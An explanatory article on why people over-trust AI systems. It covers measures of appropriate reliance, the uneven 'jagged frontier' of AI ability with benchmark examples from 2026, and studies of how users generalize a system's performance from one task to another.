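# Over-trust in AI: why people rely on systems beyond what they do reliably

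## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Over-trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is confidence in a system beyond what it does reliably. It causes harm when people act on it, as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from image-reading software or a driver in a partly automated car stops watching the road. The problem is older than AI. Psychologists described it in pilots who worked with autopilots and automatic warnings, and much of their vocabulary still applies to chatbots.

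Suppose a woman writes letters in her second language and has a chatbot correct them. For some weeks she checks the corrections in a grammar book and finds that they are good. When her son runs a fever, she asks the chatbot what dose of a medicine to give him, and gives him the dose in the answer.

Her opinion of the chatbot is *trust*, the belief or attitude that a system will perform as needed. Giving the dose is *reliance*, which means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. *Over-reliance* covers both accepting an output that is wrong and handing over a task that the system cannot do reliably. If the dose is wrong, she has over-relied. She may have over-relied even if it is right, because a few weeks of comma corrections gave her no evidence that the chatbot was reliable on medicine. *Under-reliance* means rejecting an output that is right, such as a sound grammar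 correction, or refusing a system that would have done better. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

People's trust in a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still decides that following the advice is his best option. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, which is why Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's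 advice more often, but the correlation was .425, so their scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore a poor substitute for observing which advice people accept.

### Terms from the cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what they called *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In one cockpit experiment from that period, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut the engine down. The same pilots said in interviews that they would never shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

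Shutting down the healthy engine is an error of *commission*, in which a person follows a wrong prompt. An error of *omission* is missing a problem that the system failed to flag. A pharmacist makes the first kind by dispensing a wrong dose that the software proposed, and the second by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared.

Omissions go together with *complacency*, which is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. Researchers disagree on whether complacency is separate from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that some researchers stress different causes while others see the same processes of attention and decision behind both. The review itself uses the two terms interchangeably. Keeping them apart is useful in practice because a remedy for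 one may not help with the other. The pilot who shuts down a good engine has read the alert and given it too much weight, whereas a pilot who misses a silent failure may not have been looking at all.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, which is relying on it too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped. (Algorithm aversion is a later name for one form of disuse.) John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than for as much trust as possible. The usual word for this match is *calibration*, which also describes how well a system's stated confidence fits its accuracy. The woman with the chatbot has well-calibrated trust in it on grammar, but she has no evidence for calibrating her trust in it on doses.

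### Counting acceptances and rejections

To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases with a known right answer, and the advice must be wrong in some of them. Each case then falls into one of four categories.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | *c*: over-reliance | *d*: correct rejection |

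Each row yields a pair of rates that add up to 100%:

$$\text{correct acceptance rate} = \frac{a}{a+b} \qquad \text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{c}{c+d} \qquad \text{correct rejection rate} = \frac{d}{c+d}$$

Overall acceptance is *(a + c)* divided by all cases. The share of appropriate reliance is *(a + d)* divided by all cases. When only two answers are possible, this share is also the person's final accuracy, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. The table includes omissions only if the researcher counts silence as advice, treating a missing warning as "nothing is wrong here". Researchers cannot detect omissions in an experiment where the system always offers a suggestion.

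Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. User A accepts every answer. User B accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and whenever he rejects a wrong answer, he gives the correct one instead. User C accepts 80% of the answers at random, on average 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones.

| | Overall acceptance | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
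| User A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| User B | 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 80 |
| User C | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68 |

A and B have the same score, although A let every error through and B stopped half of them. Schoeffer and colleagues' accounting explains the tie. The AI alone scores *a + b* and the person with the AI scores *a + d*, so the person adds *d − b*, the number of correct rejections minus the number of wrong ones. B's ten good rejections and ten bad ones cancel out. Which user is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong acceptance means a poisoned child and a wrong rejection means a needless call to a pharmacist, B is far safer, but the score alone doesn't show this.

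B and C accept advice equally often, but their accuracy differs by 12 percentage points because B is better at *discrimination*, the ability to tell a system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. A simple measure of discrimination is how often a person accepts right advice minus how often they accept wrong advice. This gap is 37.5 percentage points for B (87.5% minus 50%) and zero for A and C. No single rate is enough, because accuracy can hide over-reliance and a person with a low over-reliance rate may be rejecting nearly everything. Researchers therefore have to measure discrimination separately from overall acceptance.

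When a system is mostly right, anything that makes people accept more of its output will raise their score for appropriate reliance, even if their judgement is no better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an example. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no clear sign that the explanations helped people spot errors. Their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants corrected wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%).

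### Asking for an answer before the advice

When a person accepts a wrong answer, the four cells also don't show whether the advice misled her or she would have made the same mistake unaided. To tell these apart, many experimenters have participants answer before they see the advice, then let them revise.

Only disagreements are informative in this design. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) puts it, reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice coincide. Schemmer and colleagues accordingly drop the coinciding cases and compute two ratios from the rest:

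$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both ratios. Subtracting the first ratio from 1 gives an under-reliance rate, and subtracting the second from 1 gives an over-reliance rate. Both rates cover only disagreements.

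Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a classifier's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the classifier's correct one only 30% of the time, and they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 72% of the time. In this group, under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance.

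A second group, which also saw highlighting on the words that had driven the verdict, had figures of 39% and 69%. Schemmer and colleagues read this as better use of good advice rather than mere compliance, because the first ratio rose while the second did not fall significantly. That reading is reasonable but fragile, because the rise only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05) and a small real fall in the second ratio could have gone undetected in a sample of this size. Final accuracy was also close to the 50% that guessing yields, at 54% in one group and 56% in the other.

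Other before-and-after measures record movement towards the advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the advice after disagreeing with it. Neither takes account of whether the advice was right, so they added accuracy in the cases of initial disagreement. For numerical estimates there is the *weight of advice*:

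$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the advice was.

The two-step design also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that in much real work nobody forms an independent answer before the software produces one. The woman in the example, for instance, never wrote down her own guess at the dose.

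### When accepting an error is not a mistake of judgement

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to calling every accepted AI error over-reliance because this leads to contradictions, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a user disagrees with an AI in 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Fifty cases are of a familiar type, and the AI is right in 45 of them. The other fifty are unusual, and the AI is right in only 15. The AI is therefore right in 60 cases and the user in 40. If the user accepts 80% of the AI's advice regardless of type, he gets 56 cases right on average. He would get 60 right by accepting all of it, so he seems to rely on the AI too little. But 32 of his 44 errors come from accepting wrong advice and only 12 from rejecting right advice, so he also seems to rely on it too much.

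Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. The ideal decision-maker would accept the advice in the familiar cases and reject it in the unusual ones, getting 80 answers right with an acceptance rate of 50%. The user, at 80%, accepts too often. Someone who had to accept 80 pieces of advice could still get 68 answers right by choosing the best 80. The user's shortfall of 24 points splits into 12 for accepting too often (80 − 68), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 12 for accepting in the wrong places (68 − 56), which they call discrimination loss. They express both as fractions of the most that good teamwork could have added, here the 20 points between 60 and 80, so each loss is 0.6. When they reanalysed three well-known experiments this way, they found specific losses in each that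 the original interpretations had not accounted for.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling people how accurate a system is overall may correct how often they accept its output, but it does little for someone who cannot recognise an unusual case.

Sometimes people cannot tell a system's wrong answers from its right ones. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person might learn, from random errors, which do not. If all of a system's errors are random and it outperforms the person on average, the most accurate policy is to accept every answer, which produces an over-reliance rate of 100%. A high rate is therefore evidence of bad judgement only when the person could have told the wrong answers from the right ones.

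### How studies use these measures

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 experimental papers that measured it objectively. Ten use what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Ten use Schemmer and colleagues' before-and-after ratios. The other two classify outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

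The choice of measure affects whether the same behaviour counts as over-reliance. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis and keeps it after software proposes the same one, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance, while the before-and-after ratios leave the case out. Denominators also differ between papers. Suppose right advice contradicts a group's first answers 30 times, wrong advice contradicts their right first answers 10 times, and they give in to the wrong advice 5 times. Schemmer and colleagues divide by the 10 cases of wrong advice and get an over-reliance rate of 50%. Raees and Papangelis divide by all 40 disagreements and get 12.5%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates across papers therefore has to check the denominators first.

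The choice of participants and tasks also limits how far these numbers apply. Twenty of the 22 papers tested lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI in place of a working one. Raees and Papangelis add that nearly all of the research concerns classification tasks with one fixed right answer that a person can accept or reject. A chatbot's reply about a medicine might give the correct dose but the wrong interval between doses, and omit a warning about another drug. A parent might follow one part of the reply and ignore the rest, so the case would not fit into any single cell of the table.

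## Why AI is reliable at some tasks and not at similar ones

A pharmacist who can explain a rare drug interaction can almost certainly read a dosing chart, but an AI system may do well on one task and badly on another that looks no harder. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gave this unevenness its usual name, the *jagged frontier*. The term refers to the boundary between tasks an AI system does well and tasks it fails, which does not match what humans find easy or hard.

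### Where the unevenness comes from

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text, and far more text exists about some subjects than others. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave AI agents an hour and one graphics processor to reproduce the results of published papers, and every agent did worse on more recent ones. The suggested explanation is that the training data contain less about recent work, but this is a guess, and recent papers also tend to need more computing power than the agents had.

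Developers then train models further on problems whose answers a computer can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in 2025 that this produces spikes of ability around such problems, which include much of mathematics and programming. Users don't see how training shapes a model's abilities. A question about a common painkiller and one about a rarely prescribed drug may look alike to a parent, although many more web pages discuss the painkiller.

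Small changes in phrasing, formatting or the length of the context (the text the model has to work from) can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one (Gans, 2026, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*). Systems can give inconsistent answers even to identical questions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

The software around a model can also affect which tasks it does reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when the company changed two settings, one that preserved its earlier reasoning from move to move and one that condensed long histories. Two people who use one model through different apps may therefore find it reliable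 at different things.

Test results are a poor guide to these differences, partly because the tests differ from real use. If a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) has leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from programming, where models given only a bug's description named the faulty file far more often when the code came from a well-known benchmark than from elsewhere. Engineers can also tailor a system to a test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in early 2026 the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a puzzle game for which people had written custom software, and 0% on a game that was new to it.

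Even a fair test can hide weak spots in its average. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave three models 615 questions from business-school cases and graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, satisfied 88.4% of the checklist on average, but every item on only 49.6% of the questions. Small omissions add up. If a model has an independent 88.4% chance of meeting each item on a six-item checklist, it meets all six only 48% of the time. An answer that misses one item may still be useful, so the 49.6% figure understates quality.

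Scores on that benchmark differed widely between business disciplines. They differed little between numerical and non-numerical questions, or between subjective and objective ones, which is where a manager might look for weak spots.

### The consultants' experiment

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested what happens when skilled people do tasks on both sides of the frontier. They recruited 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They released the results as a working paper that September, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in March 2026.

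Each consultant worked on one of two assignments. The researchers had tested both beforehand to make sure that one was within GPT-4's abilities and the other was not. All the consultants first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, use GPT-4, or use GPT-4 with an overview of how to write good instructions for it.

For the first assignment, 385 consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. The assignment had 18 parts, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), those in the weaker half on the first task improved by 31% and those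 in the stronger half by 11%.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed sufficient on its own. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the same instructions and material.

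| Brand assignment | Correct recommendation | Coherence of the argument (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with overview | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

Correctness fell by 19 percentage points for the two AI groups taken together. The group that received the overview was correct least often, although the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Graders who did not know the right answer still rated the AI-assisted arguments as more coherent, even when the consultants had chosen the wrong brand.

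Researchers at Harvard Business School attribute the errors to over-reliance. This is plausible because most consultants could solve the case without AI, but the researchers did not record anyone's answer before they saw GPT-4's advice, so it is unclear how many people gave up a correct answer. The experiment also does not show that success with the shoe task made anyone trust GPT-4 on the brand case, because nobody did both.

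The outside-the-frontier result also rests on a single case, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, and they designed it to be hard for GPT-4. It shows that realistic consulting work can include tasks GPT-4 struggles with, but not how common those tasks are. Little other research addresses that question. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70% of experiments on generative AI at work used simple, well-defined tasks.

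For what the published version calls a full replication, specialists in shoe design regraded the original answers and confirmed the gains on the first assignment. This replication had no new participants and did not include the brand case. Models have also improved since the study. In Patel and colleagues' benchmark, which tests models without human partners, OpenAI's models gained about 23 percentage points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, roughly two years apart. A current model might well solve the brand case, so the 19 points apply to consultants using GPT-4 in 2023 and should not be used as an estimate for later systems.

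### Gans's model

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a mathematical model to explain why an uneven system is hard to use well even when it performs well on average. Each task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk (a Brownian motion), so the farther apart two tasks are, the more their answers can differ.

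The system has the correct answer at scattered places, which Gans calls knowledge points. For anything in between, its best guess lies on a straight line from one known answer to the next. If a task lies at distance *a* from the nearest knowledge point on its left and *b* from the nearest on its right, the expected squared error is:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{a \times b}{a + b}$$

The error is zero at a knowledge point and largest halfway between two of them. A gap of length 2 has a midpoint error of 0.5, and a gap of length 8 has a midpoint error of 2. Reliability therefore varies from task to task, and the user does not know where the gaps are.

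Users also run into long gaps more often than a list of the gaps would suggest, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

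When knowledge points fall at random, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length, the paradox doubles the figure. The average gap is 1/*λ*, but the gap around a randomly chosen task is 2/*λ* long on average. Since the mean error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, the error a user should expect is:

$$\text{expected error} = \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{2}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

A system that covers its subject twice as densely makes half the error on average, but the user always experiences twice the error that a typical gap in its coverage would suggest.

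Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Gans writes *q* for the user's tolerance of error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. Using the system on a task is worth 1 − *σ*²/*q*, and not using it is worth zero. A user who cannot see the gaps must decide for all tasks at once, and should adopt the system only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*).

Suppose that *λ* is 1 and *q* is 0.25. A user who judges by the typical gap expects an error of 1/6 and so a benefit of 1/3 per task. The real average error is 1/3, so he loses 1/3 per task. He over-trusts the system because he averages over gaps instead of over the tasks he would bring to it.

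A user who could see the gaps would rely on the system only where the error was below *q*. This user would benefit even if the system were too poor to use without seeing the gaps. When a user who cannot see the gaps exactly breaks even, the informed user gets about a third of the benefit of an error-free system, according to Gans's formula.

Gans treats progress in AI as an increase in the number of knowledge points. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, making the whole bridge safer. But the long spans are still four times the length of the short ones, and people still spend 80% of the crossing on them. Users also can't tell from a better average where the long spans are, so they are no better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

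Failures can still become less common. In the model, new knowledge points never increase the error on any task, and when the average error is far below the user's tolerance, blind use works almost as well as informed use. The gap between test results and experience also depends on how testers choose their questions. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users encounter them would measure the error users face. The model does not account for updates that could make a system worse at something it used to do well.

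### How uneven AI was in late 2026

One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR found that the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Most of the tasks METR used come from software and research engineering.

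For anyone who wants to hand over work unsupervised, a success rate of one half is low. Margondai and colleagues, citing an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, put the length at which models succeed 80% of the time at roughly a quarter of the 50% length. A system that completes half of all four-hour tasks would thus reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour. The drop is similar to what one would see if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. If *h* is the length at which half the attempts succeed, the success rate on a task of length *t* would then be:

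$$\text{success rate} = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

This simple formula puts the 80% length at about a third of *h*, slightly more than the estimate from Ord's analysis. It puts the 99% length at only about one-seventieth of *h*, which is three and a half minutes for the four-hour system. Estimates at such high reliability are very uncertain, but they show that a headline task length is a poor guide to how a system will do on work that has to be right nearly every time.

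ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, compares AI models with ordinary people. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs it, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve every game. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, OpenAI's new model reached 62.7% under the standard conditions used for all developers' models. The score depends on how few moves a player needs as well as whether it finishes, so it is not simply the share of games solved.

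With OpenAI's features for managing long conversations switched on, the same model scored 99.9%. ARC Prize uses the standard conditions to compare models, so the remaining gap of 37 points is valid for that purpose, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do in software built around it. Under the standard conditions, scores also varied widely with how much the model was set to reason before acting, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. Low effort did worse than no reasoning (35.2%).

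Some vision tests showed a much wider gap in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems that require looking over an image repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested that July, at 10.6%, while Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and programming tests, scored 3.5%. With three people and five problems of each type, the exam is too small for fine comparisons, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of this size. The models also tended to succeed on different problems, so experience with one model was a poor guide to another.

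These results become outdated quickly. GPT-6 Astra appeared after that exam, and by the end of November IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking, already listed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who spent the autumn learning where the September model failed would have had to check those tasks again on the new one.

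## How people judge a system on one task from its performance on another

Nobody can try a chatbot on every task before relying on it, so people watch it do a few tasks and guess how it will do on others. The woman in the earlier example trusted the chatbot with a medicine dose because it had corrected grammar well. Such guesses work fairly well for human experts, since someone who can solve a calculus problem can nearly always add. They are riskier for AI systems, which can do some hard tasks yet fail at easier ones, a pattern called the jagged frontier.

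Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the *human generalization function*. A person has seen a model *f* answer one question, *x′*. The function gives her belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer another question, *x*, correctly:

$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

A student might think a chatbot has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, then lower that to 40% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong. Seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom will probably not change her view of how well it does arithmetic.

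### A better model that does worse in use

These beliefs affect which questions people give to a model. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a model's score on it is:

$$\text{benchmark performance} = \sum_x p(x)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p(x)* is the weight of each question in the test. In everyday use people choose the questions themselves, and they choose differently for different models. Vafa and colleagues therefore define *human-deployed performance* as:

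$$\text{human-deployed performance} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

The only change is that the fixed weight on each question becomes *h(x | f)*, that question's share of all the questions people give this particular model.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries both may see that A is good only for arithmetic and conclude that B is good at all mathematics.

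| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 30 questions | 10 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Questions the user hands over | 10 | 30 |
| Correct among those handed over | 10 (100%) | 20 (67%) |

B is at least as good as A on every question, yet its answers are less reliable in use. B gives the user ten more right answers and ten wrong ones, so switching to B leaves her worse off if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps. Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two models where one is at least as good on every question, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows that some pattern of use would produce the reversal, but not that real users behave that way.

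To study how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples in an online survey, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Participants did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to prompt a revision.

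BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate. It did much better than a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. The model predicted that people would be more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

People often made reasonable inferences that turned out to be wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer about consumer spending and saving became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, got the arithmetic question wrong after answering the spending question correctly. It also worked out one footballer's final position after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle about a teammate.

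Vafa and colleagues then compared their estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models from 2023, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. For a cautious user who gives a model a question only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

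The evidence that larger models score worse is weak. The gap between first and last place is only 0.013, it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from BERT. The scores do show that people were too confident in all eight models on questions the models got wrong. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about those questions, so a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people gave the models, on average, about a 60% chance of answering them correctly.

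### Judging AI by what people find difficult

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these mistakes because they judge an AI the way examiners judge a student, by assuming a single underlying ability and treating some questions as better evidence of it than others.

Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong pupil solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 80% and 10%. If the pupil solves an easy problem, the teacher should raise her estimate of the chance that the pupil is strong from 50% to about 55%, and if the pupil fails it, she should lower it to about 5%. If the first problem is hard instead, she should raise her estimate to about 86% after a correct answer and lower it to about 31% after a wrong one.

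| The pupil's one answer | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Fails a hard problem | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 5% |

Solving a hard problem and failing an easy one are by far the most informative results. This reasoning is correct for pupils, and designers of standardised tests rely on it. It fails for an AI if the problems that people find hard are not the ones the AI finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux call the mistake *human projection* and describe it with a weight *λ* between 0 and 1:

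$$\text{perceived AI difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{human difficulty} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{actual AI difficulty}$$

Someone with a *λ* of 1 assumes that whatever troubles people also troubles the AI.

The laboratory tests used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international study of school mathematics. Each problem's difficulty was measured as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems. It failed on roughly a fifth of them at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

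The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still relied on how hard the problems were for humans. They gave it about a 90% chance of success on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. Their estimates fell by about 0.32 percentage points for each additional point of human difficulty. A separate group that predicted the results of a randomly chosen person relied on difficulty more, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply.

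Participants then saw ChatGPT solve or fail one problem and revised their prediction for another. Success on a hard problem raised their estimates more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. Judging by the regression results, seeing a hard problem rather than an easy one changed their estimates by about 13 percentage points after a success but only about 5 after a failure.

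Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether projection survives repeated experience. 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and after each one they learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both types of problem, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on one type and 23% on the other. The colour of each problem showed its type, so the best policy was to use humans for one colour and the AI for the other.

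When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both types. When the researchers presented it as a nameless black box, only 15% did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that people who project will eventually use the AI for everything or for nothing. The majority who found the best policy did neither, so clear feedback seems able to overcome the tendency to project in many people.

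The same habit can make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. They compared mistakes that other parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. If someone asks which car seat to buy, telling them where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than recommending baby food, although neither answers the question.

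About 450 people saw the chatbot Dewey make reasonable mistakes, and about as many saw it make unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes lowered belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of people who saw unreasonable mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. About 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use Dewey, so the effect on later use is much less certain than the effect on link choice. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so people put off by an unreasonable mistake were avoiding a mostly good source.

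### How belief carries over between tasks

People who have used a system for one task carry their opinion of it over to the next. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people's opinion of a system on one task carries over to another. They had 240 Americans do three tasks with one simulated assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They chose these figures for contrast, not to describe any real system.

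Each participant did ten rounds of each task, for 7,200 rounds in all, and the order of the tasks was random. In every round, they either answered the question themselves or handed it to the assistant. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their belief was at the end of one task, their opening belief on the next was 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. Some of this could reflect people who are optimistic about everything, although the main analysis partly adjusts for this. The random order of the tasks offers a further check. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted opening beliefs, but not once the analysis accounted for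 what participants believed, so accuracy seems to have mattered through the impression it left.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but this standard is too strict. The same system produced all the answers, and a developer who made it good at one task may well have made it good at others. Some carry-over is sensible, but it misleads people when accuracy differs between tasks as sharply as it did here.

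Participants also learned slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In the version they used, the Beta-Binomial model, the learner treats her opening belief as if it were a record of *n*₀ earlier answers. After the *t*-th real answer, her belief changes by:

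$$\text{change in belief} = \frac{\text{outcome} - \text{current belief}}{n_0 + t}$$

The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A large *n*₀ makes a belief hard to shift. To estimate *n*₀ for each participant, the researchers asked participants beforehand what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the formula required. That estimate uses fewer than half of the rounds because many answers to the hypothetical questions failed quality checks. Looser criteria gave similar figures of 47% to 49%.

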